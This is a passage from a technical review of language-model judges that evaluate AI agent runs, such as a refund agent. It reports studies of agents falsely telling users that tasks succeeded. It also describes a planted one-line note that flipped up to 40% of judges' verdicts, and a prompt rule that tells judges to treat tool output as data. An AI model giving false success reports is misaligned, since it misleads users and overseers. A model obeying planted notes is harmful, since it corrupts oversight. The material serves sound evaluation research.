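| Policy | Did the agent follow the remaining rules? | It refunds 120 dollars without deducting the fee |
| Use of results | Did the agent read each result correctly and respond to any error? | The check returns "not eligible", and it refunds anyway |
| Reply | Which message supports each claim in the reply? | It promises the money by tomorrow, and no result gives a date |

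Apart from the outcome question, the questions overlap as little as possible. If "tool choice", "order" and "policy" all covered the missing eligibility check, one fault would look like three. An agent that refunds the full 120 dollars will still fail both "policy" and "outcome", but that overlap is useful because the policy answer explains why the outcome was wrong.

The judge must answer the question about the reply with a message number rather than a yes or no. Mohammadi's judge accepted invented promises even though its prompt included a rule against unsupported claims. Requiring a judge to name a source for each claim may make it less likely to accept invented ones, although nobody has yet shown this for agent runs.

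For each question, the judge gives a verdict of "pass", "fail" or "unresolved", the messages it relied on, and a short reason. For the corrupt success, in which the refund is message 8 because the agent skipped a call, one answer could be:

```json
{
  "question": "tool_choice",
  "verdict": "fail",
  "messages": [7, 8],
  "reason": "The policy requires an eligibility check, and the agent refunded without one."
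}
```

A program can already answer the questions about outcome and order, so the shop could leave them out of the prompt or give the judge the program's answers.

### One request for the whole run

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each of its 305 tasks is a chain of subgoals, 9.2 on average, such as creating a spreadsheet, adding totals and inserting a chart. For every step, the judge decides which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it.

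The first design asked the judge about every combination of step and subgoal, which for a typical run of 55 steps and 9 subgoals means 495 requests before any follow-up questions. A later design used one request per step and included the judge's answers for the previous steps. This was slow because the requests had to run one after another, and the judge was largely reusing information from earlier requests. The final design therefore makes a single request, with all the steps and a screenshot of each in one prompt.

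A request could reach 500 megabytes, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests of this kind. (Tool calls in text take up far less space than screenshots, so most developers would have a wider choice.)

People labelled the same runs, which had up to 149 steps. The first four rows below give macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" so that the rarer answer counts as much as the more common one. The judges used their maximum reasoning setting.

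| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step targets | 97.0% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 61.9% | 58.9% | 91.6% |
| Whether the step makes progress | 74.7% | 52.8% | 94.1% |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 94.3% | 93.3% | 97.6% |
| Subgoals with the right final status | 94.1% | 91.2% | 95.6% |
| Cost per run | $0.82 | $0.05 | |

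The judges were nearly as good as a second person at recognising what the agent was trying to do and whether it finished. They were much worse at deciding whether a subgoal was possible. People called the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of steps, but Sol did so in only 5.1%. With reasoning turned off, Sol did so in 9.7%, so reasoning made this error worse.

A judge of the returns agent could make a similar mistake. If the return window has closed, the agent should refuse the refund or pass the case on, but a judge that assumes every request can be fulfilled may count either action as a failure. Including the policy and the eligibility result in the judge's prompt should help.

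### One step at a time

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) limits the judge to what the agent knew when it acted. For each step, the judge receives the list of tools, the conversation up to that point and the agent's new message. It does not see later steps or its own earlier verdicts. It then writes a critique and marks whether the step contains an error.

They used this method on τ-bench's retail tasks and on a set of data-analysis tasks. Three experienced annotators reviewed the errors that the judges flagged, and decided whether each flag was in the right place and whether the critique gave the right reason. On a trial batch of 15 runs that all three reviewed, their agreement was good (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Adding up the published counts gives these results:

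| Judge | Flags | Right place | Right place and right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 248 | 87% | 60% |

Pisupati and colleagues summarise the results a little more favourably, reporting about 88% agreement on location and 65% on reasoning for the strongest judge. By either set of figures, a judge often finds the right step but explains the problem badly. For GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning, 112 of the 362 correctly placed flags had a wrong or inadequate explanation. A developer who used the critiques to fix an agent would be misled fairly often.

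Qwen3 had about the same precision as GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning but found fewer errors on the same runs (216 correctly placed flags compared with 362). Because the annotators reviewed only what the judges had flagged, nobody knows how many errors all three judges missed.

These percentages aren't comparable with OSWorld-Pro's. Wang and colleagues had labels for every step, so their scores fall when the judge misses something, while Pisupati and colleagues' scores don't. The tasks and judge models also differ, so the two studies don't show which design is more accurate.

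### Hindsight

A judge that reads the whole run may assess a step using facts the agent only learned later. Suppose a customer asks to return "my last order", and the agent looks up the most recent one, a speaker. The customer then explains that they meant the headphones. To a judge that has read the whole run, the first lookup seems like a mistake, though it was sensible at the time.

Giving a judge the whole run can also lead it to miss a real fault. If the agent issues the refund before checking eligibility, and the check then returns "eligible", a whole-run judge may well pass the run because it contains both calls and a favourable result. A judge given only the run up to the refund request has no eligibility result to rely on, so it is more likely to detect that the agent had no grounds for the refund.

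Judging step by step doesn't show whether the agent will later correct an error or do what it said it would. If the agent has read the policy but not yet checked eligibility, it has made no error, because it can still check. It makes an error only if it requests the refund without checking. To avoid premature flags, Pisupati and colleagues tell the judge to assume that the agent will do what it has announced, unless the run is ending.

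The results are also harder to interpret because the annotators saw the whole run and the judges were given only part of it. Some of the flags the annotators rejected may have been reasonable given that part alone.

A judge needs the later steps to answer some questions. In OSWorld-Pro, if an agent abandons an attempt and starts again, the step that counts as completing a subgoal is the one in the final attempt, and a judge can't tell which attempt is final without reading the rest of the run.

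Fan and colleagues give the judge the whole run but instruct it to assess each step using only the information available at that point. This takes little compute, but it relies on the judge ignoring the later steps in its prompt, and Fan and colleagues did not measure how well it does so.

For the returns agent, a reasonable compromise would be to send the judge the whole run in one request, and in a second request to send only the run up to the call to `issue_refund` and ask whether the agent had grounds for it. The other four calls change nothing, so they hardly need separate requests.

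### TRACE and the evidence bank

*Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes TRACE, a method later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. TRACE checks an agent's reasoning against what the tools have returned so far, so nobody has to write a reference path.

After each call, a program stores the tool's name, its arguments and its result as one piece of evidence, eₜ. The evidence bank after step t is everything collected up to then:

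Eₜ = {e₁, e₂, …, eₜ}

Before each call, the agent writes a thought, a short text that explains what it will do and why. The judge compares the thought at step t with the bank from the previous step, Eₜ₋₁. The thought fails if it states a specific fact that the bank doesn't contain or that contradicts it. Plans and reasonable inferences pass. The score for the run is

unsupported share = steps with an unsupported thought / all steps

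Here is how it would work on the refund run without the eligibility check:

| Step | Evidence bank before the step | Agent's thought | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | "I need the customer's account." | Yes, this is a plan |
| 2 | Account | "Next I'll look up the order." | Yes, this is a plan |
| 3 | Account, order | "The headphones cost 120 dollars. I'll read the fee rules." | Yes, the order gives the price |
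| 4 | Account, order, policy | "The order is eligible, so I'll refund 108 dollars." | No, nothing shows that it is eligible |

If the thought with the final reply is sound, the unsupported share is 1/5, or 0.2. The order of the lookups doesn't affect this share, because the judge checks only whether the evidence is in the bank.

TRACE looks for unsupported statements, not missing calls, so whether it catches a skipped check depends on what the agent writes. If the thought at step 4 were just "I'll refund 108 dollars", it would pass as a plan, although the agent would have skipped the same check. TRACE also needs the agent's reasoning, which a trace may not include.

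TRACE also measures efficiency. Once the agent has reached a correct answer, the judge picks out the smallest set of evidence needed to derive it:

efficiency = necessary evidence / all evidence

This suits research questions better than refunds. The 108 dollars follows from the price and the fee, so a judge that took the definition literally could discard the eligibility result as unnecessary and give a careful agent a lower score.

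Kim and colleagues tested TRACE on 761 runs, most of which contained planted faults, and compared it with the same models reading the full dialogue without a bank. The figures are the accuracy of the judge's labels, first without the bank and then with it:

| Judge | Unsupported thoughts | Unnecessary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.7% → 95.2% | 86.1% → 94.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% → 95.4% | 81.5% → 94.2% |
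| o3-mini | 94.7% → 94.7% | 90.2% → 94.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% → 96.0% | 76.6% → 90.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.6% → 93.8% | 55.7% → 70.5% |

The bank helped most with unnecessary steps. On a second dataset, however, four of the five judges changed by less than two percentage points on that measure, while the fifth, the small Llama model, improved from 44.6% to 64.1%.

The accuracy on unsupported thoughts is less impressive than it looks, because most steps are sound. Only 251 of the 761 runs contained planted unsupported thoughts. If one in five steps in each of those runs had such a thought, a judge that never flagged anything would score about 93%. The faults were also fairly clear-cut. GPT-4o wrote them, and Kim and colleagues kept only examples that three models all accepted as valid.

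It's also unclear how much of the gain on unsupported thoughts comes from the bank itself. TRACE checks each thought separately against earlier evidence, while the comparison judge reads the whole dialogue. Checking thoughts separately could account for some of the improvement, much as splitting an answer into claims did in *Ragas*.

### Finding the faulty step

A developer who knows that a run failed still has to find out where it went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the judge names exactly that step. In the run with the speaker, the mistake step is the call that looked up the wrong order, so a judge that names the 180-dollar refund instead gets no credit.

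*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced the Who&When benchmark, describes two ways to search a log for an error. In the first, the judge sees the log grow one step at a time, checks whether the newest step contains an error, and stops when it finds one. The second is a binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the log under consideration until one step remains.

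Step-by-step search and binary search are both fragile on long runs. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of sound steps and the real mistake is at step 51. The chance that a step-by-step search reaches that step without a false alarm is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A binary search of 64 steps needs only six requests, but one wrong answer discards the half that contains the mistake. If each answer is right 90% of the time, all six are right in only about 53% of runs.

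In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) set a harder task. They collected 148 traces of agents answering research questions or fixing software, and annotators marked 841 errors in them. A judge had to find the errors and assign each to a category, such as choosing the wrong tool or misreading a result. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the category right for 18% of errors on the research tasks and 5% on the software tasks. It scored 55% and 24% for location alone, so categorizing the errors was a large part of the difficulty on the research tasks.

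Those models date from early 2025. Fan and colleagues give more recent figures, from 1,000 runs in which people labelled all 8,509 agent steps. The best of their 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly. People were not far ahead, as two independent annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps. A separate group relabelled 100 of the runs without seeing any model's suggestions and matched the final labels on 84.1% of steps.

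The same judge scored 65.8% on finding the first error in a run. This is harder than labelling each step because one early mistake makes many later steps wrong, and a judge can label most of those correctly while missing the first error. The score slightly overstates how often the judge finds errors, because a run without errors counts as a success if the judge flags nothing. That helps explain how Llama 3.2 3B scored 37.5% on first errors despite labelling only 35.3% of steps correctly.

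On the τ²-bench runs, which are the closest to the refund example, the top score for finding the first error was 65.6%. The first error in these runs tended to come later, often when the agent broke the policy or misread a new request from the user. Zhu and Pu report a much lower range of 10% to 24% on failed runs from existing systems, but they included only failures, so judges could not gain credit for passing a clean run. The step a judge marks as faulty is best treated as a place to start looking.

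### Long runs and their cost

Judges do worse as runs get longer. On the longest quarter of runs in each of Fan and colleagues' datasets, judges scored 4 to 13 percentage points lower at labelling steps and 11 to 22 points lower at finding the first error. Deshpande and colleagues found that judges were less accurate at locating errors in longer traces (a correlation of −0.38). Longer runs may also be harder in other ways, so length might not be the only cause.

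Some traces are too long to fit into the prompt. The software traces in *TRAIL* averaged about 617,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest research trace had 7.5 million. Three of the eight models could not process the software traces.

The first thing to remove is repeated text, because a raw trace can repeat the whole conversation in the input of every model call, and one copy is enough for the judge. If the run is still too long, the developer can truncate, summarise or split it. The results on length don't show which works best, so the choice depends on what information each may lose.

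**Truncation** often keeps the beginning and end of a run and drops the middle. In the refund run, that could remove the eligibility check. It is safer to keep every call with its arguments, shorten only the long results, and mark each cut so that the judge can answer "unresolved".

**Summaries** tend to hide steps that the agent skipped. "The agent verified the order and issued the refund" could describe the correct run or the one without the eligibility check. If a language model writes the summary, it can also introduce mistakes that the judge cannot notice. Having a program list the calls avoids both problems, and a model can then summarise only the long texts the agent read, such as web pages.

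**Splitting** the run keeps all the text but separates related steps. The eligibility result might be in one part and the refund in the next, where the refund would seem to have no basis. Each part therefore needs a record of what came before. TRACE's evidence bank provides one, though it grows with the run. Wang and colleagues' design, which used one request per step, carried forward only the subgoals of earlier steps. That record is much shorter, but a judge could not learn from it whether an order was eligible.

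Another option is to split the run by question. Checking the order of calls requires only the list of calls and their times. Checking the reply requires the reply and the tool results but not the agent's reasoning, which seems to have made Ghafouri's judges more likely to accept misreported values.

The cost depends mainly on how often the judge reads the same text. If a run has n steps of about equal length, a single request reads n steps' worth of text. A judge that receives the full history at each step reads

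1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2

steps' worth, which is (n + 1) / 2 times as much. For the six agent messages in the refund run, that is 3.5 times as much text, and for a run of 55 steps it is 28 times.

In OSWorld-Pro, the average prompt had about 145,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol cost 82 cents per run, and roughly 58 cents of that was for reading the prompt. At the same prices, judging each step with its full history would cost about $16 per run for reading alone. Many providers charge less for text repeated from an earlier request, so the actual cost could be much lower. Human review costs even more. Wang and colleagues' annotators spent between 5 and 20 hours on each run.

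## Judges that gather their own evidence

A judge that only reads the record of a run depends on what the tools returned, and a tool can return "completed" when nothing has changed. *RECEIPT* (2026) calls this a false return. For example, when a program asks for confirmation and nobody is there to answer, it can reach the end of its input, skip the action and exit with a success code.

*OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, includes an example in which a user asks an agent to turn off an email auto-reply. The agent picks the right account and calls the right tool, which returns no error. The agent then tells the user that it succeeded, quoting the returned value and the time of the update. But it has stored text in a field meant for true or false, and the system treats any non-empty text as true, so the auto-reply stays on.

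*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes a tool's response from its effect. An operation with several parts may complete only some of them and still return success. For example, a refund tool could mark an order as refunded without sending the money.

Some evidence never reaches the trace. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) points out that an agent's success at a computer task may depend on files or settings that its screenshots don't show. A shop can add payment records to each trace, but that covers only the records it thought to include. A program can compare the end state with a correct one, but someone has to write down the correct state first, and nobody does that for each new customer. An agentic judge can query the database, open files or rerun code before it decides.

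### The loop of checks

You and colleagues describe such a judge as a loop:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ)

oₜ = Ω(aₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

ŷ = g(s_T)

Here sₜ is the judge's findings so far, starting with the item being judged and any context supplied with it. The policy π is the judge's way of choosing checks, not the shop's rules. It selects a check aₜ, and Ω returns an observation oₜ, which the function u adds to the findings. After T checks, g turns the findings into the verdict ŷ.

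Suppose `issue_refund(108)` returned "completed" but the payment failed:

| Findings so far | Check | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| The policy requires a refund of 108 dollars, and the tool returned "completed" | Read the refunds on order A-1001 | One refund of 108 dollars, marked "failed" |
| The recorded refund failed | Look for a second attempt | None |
| The customer is due 108 dollars and has received 0 | None needed | |

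The judge fails the outcome but not the agent's conduct. It still needs the trace to assess whether the agent followed the procedure.

The checks can follow a fixed list or depend on earlier observations. The broad definition in You et al. also covers judges that examine one another's reasoning without looking anything up. It excludes a plain majority vote, which only repeats the same overall judgement.

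### The first experiment

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Agent-as-a-Judge* and tested the idea on software projects. They wrote 55 AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total, such as saving images to a given folder. Three open-source coding agents, all using GPT-4o, attempted the tasks. For each requirement, the agentic judge mapped the project's files, found and read the relevant ones, and decided whether the agent had met it.

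Three experts judged the same work separately and then debated until they agreed. The table gives the share of requirements on which each judge matched their final decision:

| Agent judged | Plain judge | Agentic judge | Plain judge with trajectory | Agentic judge with trajectory | Average expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 84% | 89% | 69% | 92% | 89% |
| GPT-Pilot | 65% | 84% | 72% | 87% | 85% |
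| OpenHands | 60% | 90% | 71% | 90% | 86% |

The plain judge's 84% agreement with the experts on MetaGPT is less impressive given that the agent met only 22% of the requirements. A judge that always answered "not met" would have agreed with the experts on 78%. For OpenHands, such a judge would have agreed on 57%, so the plain judge's 60% was barely better.

Access to the files seems to explain much of the gain. On OpenHands, the judge agreed with the experts 65% of the time when it could only answer questions, 76% when it also had a map of the project, 82% when it could also read files, and 90% when it could also locate the relevant ones. Zhuge and colleagues chose the judge's components partly from such tests on the same tasks, so the agreement may be slightly inflated.

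The experts spent 86.5 hours, which would cost about $1,300 at $15 an hour. The agentic judge took about two hours and cost $30.58. The plain judge took 11 minutes but cost almost as much, $29.63, because it did not select what to read.

### AJ-Bench

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, ran a broader test, with 155 tasks and 516 labelled trajectories in three domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Trajectories | What the agentic judge can do |
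|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 61 | 183 | Search the web and open the pages an answer cites |
| Files and databases | 42 | 229 | Inspect the files or query the database |
| Office software | 52 | 104 | Operate the computer and look back at earlier steps |

For the second and third domains, Shi and colleagues rebuilt the end state by replaying the agent's recorded actions, so the judge worked in the environment as the agent had left it. Most labels came from people or from human-reviewed checking scripts, but for the broad web searches, six language models voted on the labels.

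They ran two models both as plain judges, which only read the material, and as agentic judges. The figures are F1 scores without tools and then with them, averaged over three runs:

| Task type | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 61% → 66% | 64% → 72% |
| Deep web search | 68% → 76% | 63% → 82% |
| Files | 60% → 68% | 60% → 73% |
| Databases | 66% → 67% | 66% → 73% |
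| Presentations | 45% → 76% | 58% → 83% |
| Text documents | 48% → 72% | 70% → 79% |
| Spreadsheets | 64% → 82% | 70% → 80% |
| Average | 59.0% → 72.4% | 64.5% → 77.3% |

The average gains of 13.4 and 12.9 points give the three small office groups as much weight as the larger ones. Weighting by the number of trajectories instead gives gains of about 10 points for GPT-5 mini and 14 for DeepSeek.

A stronger model can make up for some of the missing access. Gemini 3 Pro, the best plain judge, averaged 75.1%, above GPT-5 mini with tools and below DeepSeek with tools.

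The database tasks are the closest to the refund example, and there the gains were the smallest for both models. The published error rates imply that 47 of the 100 database runs were successes, so a judge that passed every run would have an F1 score of about 64%. The error rates themselves are more informative:

| | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed database runs passed | 46% → 35% | 70% → 57% |
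| Correct database runs rejected | 26% → 29% | 11% → 6% |
| Failed file runs passed | 42% → 38% | 50% → 49% |
| Correct file runs rejected | 34% → 25% | 30% → 9% |

Even with access to the database, DeepSeek passed more than half of the failed runs. On file tasks, nearly all of its improvement came from rejecting fewer correct runs. A shop that uses a judge to catch wrong refunds would care more about the failed runs that the judge passes.

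Shi and colleagues tried four more models on three of the task types. Tools helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fell from 70% to 63% on file tasks. The agent framework also matters. With a different one, GPT-5 mini with tools scored 51% on broad web searches, below the 61% it had reached without tools.

### Where the advantage disappears

You and colleagues compared five agentic judges with three ordinary reasoning judges on three benchmarks, and found "no uniform agentic advantage". These are the overall scores, some from the original papers and some from their own runs:

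| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge, an agentic judge that can run code | 89.1% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| The other four agentic judges | 52.0–87.6% | 50.2–66.9% | 44.8–51.9% |
| The three ordinary judges | 80.1–86.0% | 70.4–73.9% | 64.6–67.7% |

This is weak evidence about judging agents, because each item in these benchmarks is a prompt with two finished answers, and the judge picks the better one. An agentic judge has no database to query or end state to inspect, so most of the evidence it could gather is missing. Running code may still help it judge a maths answer.

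The judges also mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which may be poor at choosing checks and reading the results. The ordinary judges had been trained specifically for judging, while two of the agentic methods ran on a general-purpose model, so the judges differed in training as well as in method. AJ-Bench avoids this problem by testing the same model with and without tools.

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) poses a more direct challenge. It compared judges on 614 runs of agents that operate desktop computers, phones and websites. When both used the same 4-billion-parameter model, the best passive judge agreed with the benchmarks' own checks 65.2% of the time on average, and VAGEN, an agentic judge from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), agreed 64.0% of the time. The passive judge took a majority vote of four attempts, which may have helped it. A different agentic design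 reached 69.6%, which fell to 68.1% when the much larger GPT-5.4 replaced its judge model.

Wang, Lu and colleagues attribute the low ceiling to poor decisions about what to check and when to stop. In one task, the agent had to put notes on every slide of a presentation. The judge, GPT-5.4, requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict, although finding one slide without notes would have been enough to show that the agent had failed. The researchers then trained the small model on the results of its own checks, with a higher reward for correct verdicts that needed no inspection. Its agreement rose from 69.6% to 74.1%.

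### Read-only access and snapshots

A judge that can change the records may destroy evidence or cause harm of its own. The judge of the refund run needs to read payments but does not need to call `issue_refund`. Mansoor and colleagues require checks to be read-only so that repeating one is safe. A database account without write permission is better protection than an instruction not to change anything. If the judge has to rerun code, it should do so in an isolated copy.

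A judge can change a desktop application just by inspecting it, so Wang, Lu and colleagues gave each judging attempt its own copy of the end state. They made the copies by replaying the agent's actions, and kept only runs that had the same outcome in six replays. A shop can't safely do this with its live payment system, because replaying a run that paid a customer would pay them again.

A snapshot, a copy of the relevant records saved at the end of the run, avoids the problem. It also excludes later changes. If an employee corrects a wrong refund the next morning, a judge that reads the live records that afternoon could pass the agent despite its mistake. *Agent World Model* (2026) gives its judge read-only access to the database from both before and after the run, so the judge can distinguish the agent's changes from what was already there.

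*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes two precautions. Its software copies every table before the test system deletes the database, and does not label a run if that copy is missing. It also sets an explicit row limit on each query, because the test system otherwise cuts results to 100 rows without warning. A judge could easily miss a duplicate refund in a shortened list.

The snapshot can also come too early and miss a refund, because some systems take a few seconds to show an update. Mansoor and colleagues handle this by checking again and allowing the answer "unknown". They also compare values such as the amount, because a record can exist and still be incomplete.

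### Delay, mistaken checks and hostile text

Each check adds a tool call and usually another request to the judge's model, and the delays add up when one check depends on the last. VAGEN tries to save time by looking first at the final screen and the run's history, and probing files or settings only if those leave doubt. This is sensible when problems show up in that first look. In the auto-reply example everything visible looked fine, so a judge working this way might stop too soon. A single query of the payment records is quick enough to make for every refund.

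A judge can gather the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. When DeepSeek-V3.2 judged AJ-Bench's database runs, only about 9% of its errors came from failing to call a needed tool or choosing the wrong one. The rest came from misreading what a tool returned or reasoning badly from correct evidence.

In one file task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content to a new folder, but left one copy of each behind. The judge found all seven pairs of duplicates, considered the correct reading of the instruction, and then accepted the agent's reading as "defensible".

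Errors can also carry over from one check to the next. Zhuge and colleagues removed the memory of past judgements from their design because one mistake tended to cause others. Recording the judge's own checks makes sense, so that a person can see whether it queried the right order.

An agentic judge also reads more text that other people control. A customer could write, "An expert has confirmed that this refund is correct", and a web page or file could contain instructions aimed at the judge. *APEX-Harm* (2026), a benchmark of agent safety, tells its judge in the prompt to treat tool responses as data and never as instructions.

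Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, measured how much a false note can sway a judge that has tools. They added a one-sentence note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five datasets, the note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still gave the run a failing verdict.

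A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts cut these harmful reversals from 18% to 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the instruction, the note also corrected fewer of the wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%. Brown and colleagues wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note to expect, so it may work less well against other text.

The note had about half as much effect inside the agent's run as in the judge's instructions. A false claim in a customer's message may therefore have less effect on the judge than one in its instructions, though a customer who wants a refund has a reason to keep trying.

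## Errors that language-model judges make on agent runs

An agent's own messages can mislead a judge, just as a false note from outside the run swayed Brown and colleagues' judges. An agent that has failed may still tell the customer that everything is done. Judges do much worse on such runs than Mohammadi's and Ghafouri's results with planted faults suggest.

### How common false success is

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted false successes in 9,876 runs from the public τ²-bench leaderboard, with agents from eight model families. The benchmark had scored 1,730 of the runs as failures. A program sorted these failures by searching each agent's last message for set phrases. "Has been processed" counted towards a false success, and "I cannot" towards an honest failure. Human labels matched the program's for 91.5% of the 200 failures that were also labelled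 by hand.

A second set came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents use simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. Some of these agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret a message to learn which outcome they reported. Advani took 1,879 failed runs from two agent designs that sometimes report failure.

| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
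|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | Left out |

These figures are shares of failures. False successes made up about one in ten of all runs on airline and retail tasks. The AppWorld figure isn't comparable with the others because it comes from older models such as GPT-4o.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check and change the system, which may make false claims of success rarer. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on only 15 false successes in one domain of this type. The rate of false successes also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

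The τ²-bench label "false success" can include runs in which the agent truthfully reported what it did, because the program checks the last message and the benchmark's score but not whether the agent made the call described in that message. If the returns agent refunded the full 120 dollars and truthfully said so, the run would count as a false success. Mistakes in the benchmark could also cause correct runs to be labeled false successes. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in half of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, and τ²-bench may share some of them.

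### How well judges detected it

Five judges evaluated 295 of the τ²-bench runs. For each run, a judge output a yes or no on whether the agent had completed the task, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Advani combined these into a suspicion score s, equal to the confidence for a no and 1 minus the confidence for a yes.

The measure of success was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random false success gets a higher suspicion score than a random true success, with ties counting half:

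AUROC = P(s_false > s_true) + ½ P(s_false = s_true)

Suppose a judge passes a correct refund run with confidence 0.9 and a false success with confidence 0.7. Their suspicion scores are 0.1 and 0.3. The judge passed both runs but ranked them correctly, because the false success has the higher suspicion score. The ranking measure is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing, and below 0.5 when the judge tends to rank pairs the wrong way round.

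| What the judge received | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full run | 0.576 | 0.488 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| The run without its closing message | 0.640 | 0.521 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| The run and a five-point checklist | 0.576 | 0.494 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Requests, tool calls and results only | 0.605 | 0.545 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
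| The run, to examine turn by turn | 0.590 | 0.458 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| The run and the task specification | 0.632 | 0.529 | 0.528 | Not tested | Not tested |

No judge exceeded 0.65 under any condition. The checklist asked about tool errors, required confirmations, refusals and handovers, among other things. Refusals and handovers can be the right response under the policy, so the checklist may have misled judges.

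Advani attributes these errors to judges trusting confident wording. The judges' AUROC for distinguishing false successes from honest failures was between 0.18 and 0.30, meaning they tended to be less suspicious of agents that falsely claimed success than of agents that admitted failure. In another test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honest failures to sound confident. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs.

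Removing the closing message helped four of the five judges, each by at most 0.08. The wording therefore matters, but it can't be the whole explanation.

Missing information probably accounts for some of the rest. The standard prompts did not include the policy, so a judge had no basis for marking a 120-dollar refund as wrong. Adding the task specification, which lists the expected actions, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.632. Advani compares the 0.632 with the 0.640 for runs without a closing message and concludes that judges fail to use the information. The 0.576 for the full run is a fairer baseline, because the specification was added to the full run. Still, 0.632 is a poor result for a judge given the list of correct actions.

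On AppWorld, judges had to tell 100 false successes from 100 honest failures, using only the sequence of calls and sometimes the task. The best AUROC was 0.54. This is weak evidence about whether judges can detect failure, because all 200 runs had failed. A judge that correctly failed every run with equal confidence would score 0.5.

Advani suggests that these judges treated long sequences of calls as a sign of finished work. This explanation fits the results on the hardest tasks, where false successes averaged 51 calls and honest failures 34. On the easiest tasks the averages were 23 and 37, so a judge relying on length would have rated the false successes as more suspect and scored above 0.5.

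*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its judge could generally tell when an agent's tool calls contradicted its claim of success, but gives no rate. In one run, an agent that had not looked at the page said it could see a flight reservation, then added the flights to the user's calendar.

### A simple text classifier

Advani also trained classifiers to separate false from true successes on τ²-bench. They count words and two-word phrases, with less weight on those that appear in most runs, and a small statistical model turns the counts into a score. Here are the AUROCs for two such models:

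| Where the test runs come from | Logistic regression | Boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of the same data | 0.913 | 0.940 |
| An agent model absent from training | 0.904 | 0.913 |
| Tasks absent from training | 0.849 | 0.825 |
| The other domain (airline or retail) | 0.696 | 0.665 |

The classifiers lose little of their advantage on an unfamiliar agent, more on new tasks, and most of it in a new domain. With 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, logistic regression's score recovered to 0.827, but the boosted trees got worse.

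The labels may also have made the task easier. The program picked only false successes that contain a completion phrase and no admission of failure, while a true success can end in a correct refusal. Removing the closing message from each run lowered the AUROC only from 0.932 to 0.924. However, that test appears to have used tasks the classifier had already seen, so the classifier could have learned which tasks agents often fail.

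On AppWorld, boosted trees scored 0.953 on new tasks at separating false successes from failures that the agent reported as failures. The agent's own status report already separates these two groups. A shop would need to separate false successes from real ones.

Advani also reports that when each flagged 10% of runs for review, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. These percentages aren't comparable either, because false successes were much more common in the judge's test set. Recall equals precision times the share of runs flagged, divided by the share of runs that are false successes. The published precisions (50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge) therefore imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and 45% of the judge's. Even perfect flagging of 10% of the judge's set could have caught only 22% of its false successes.

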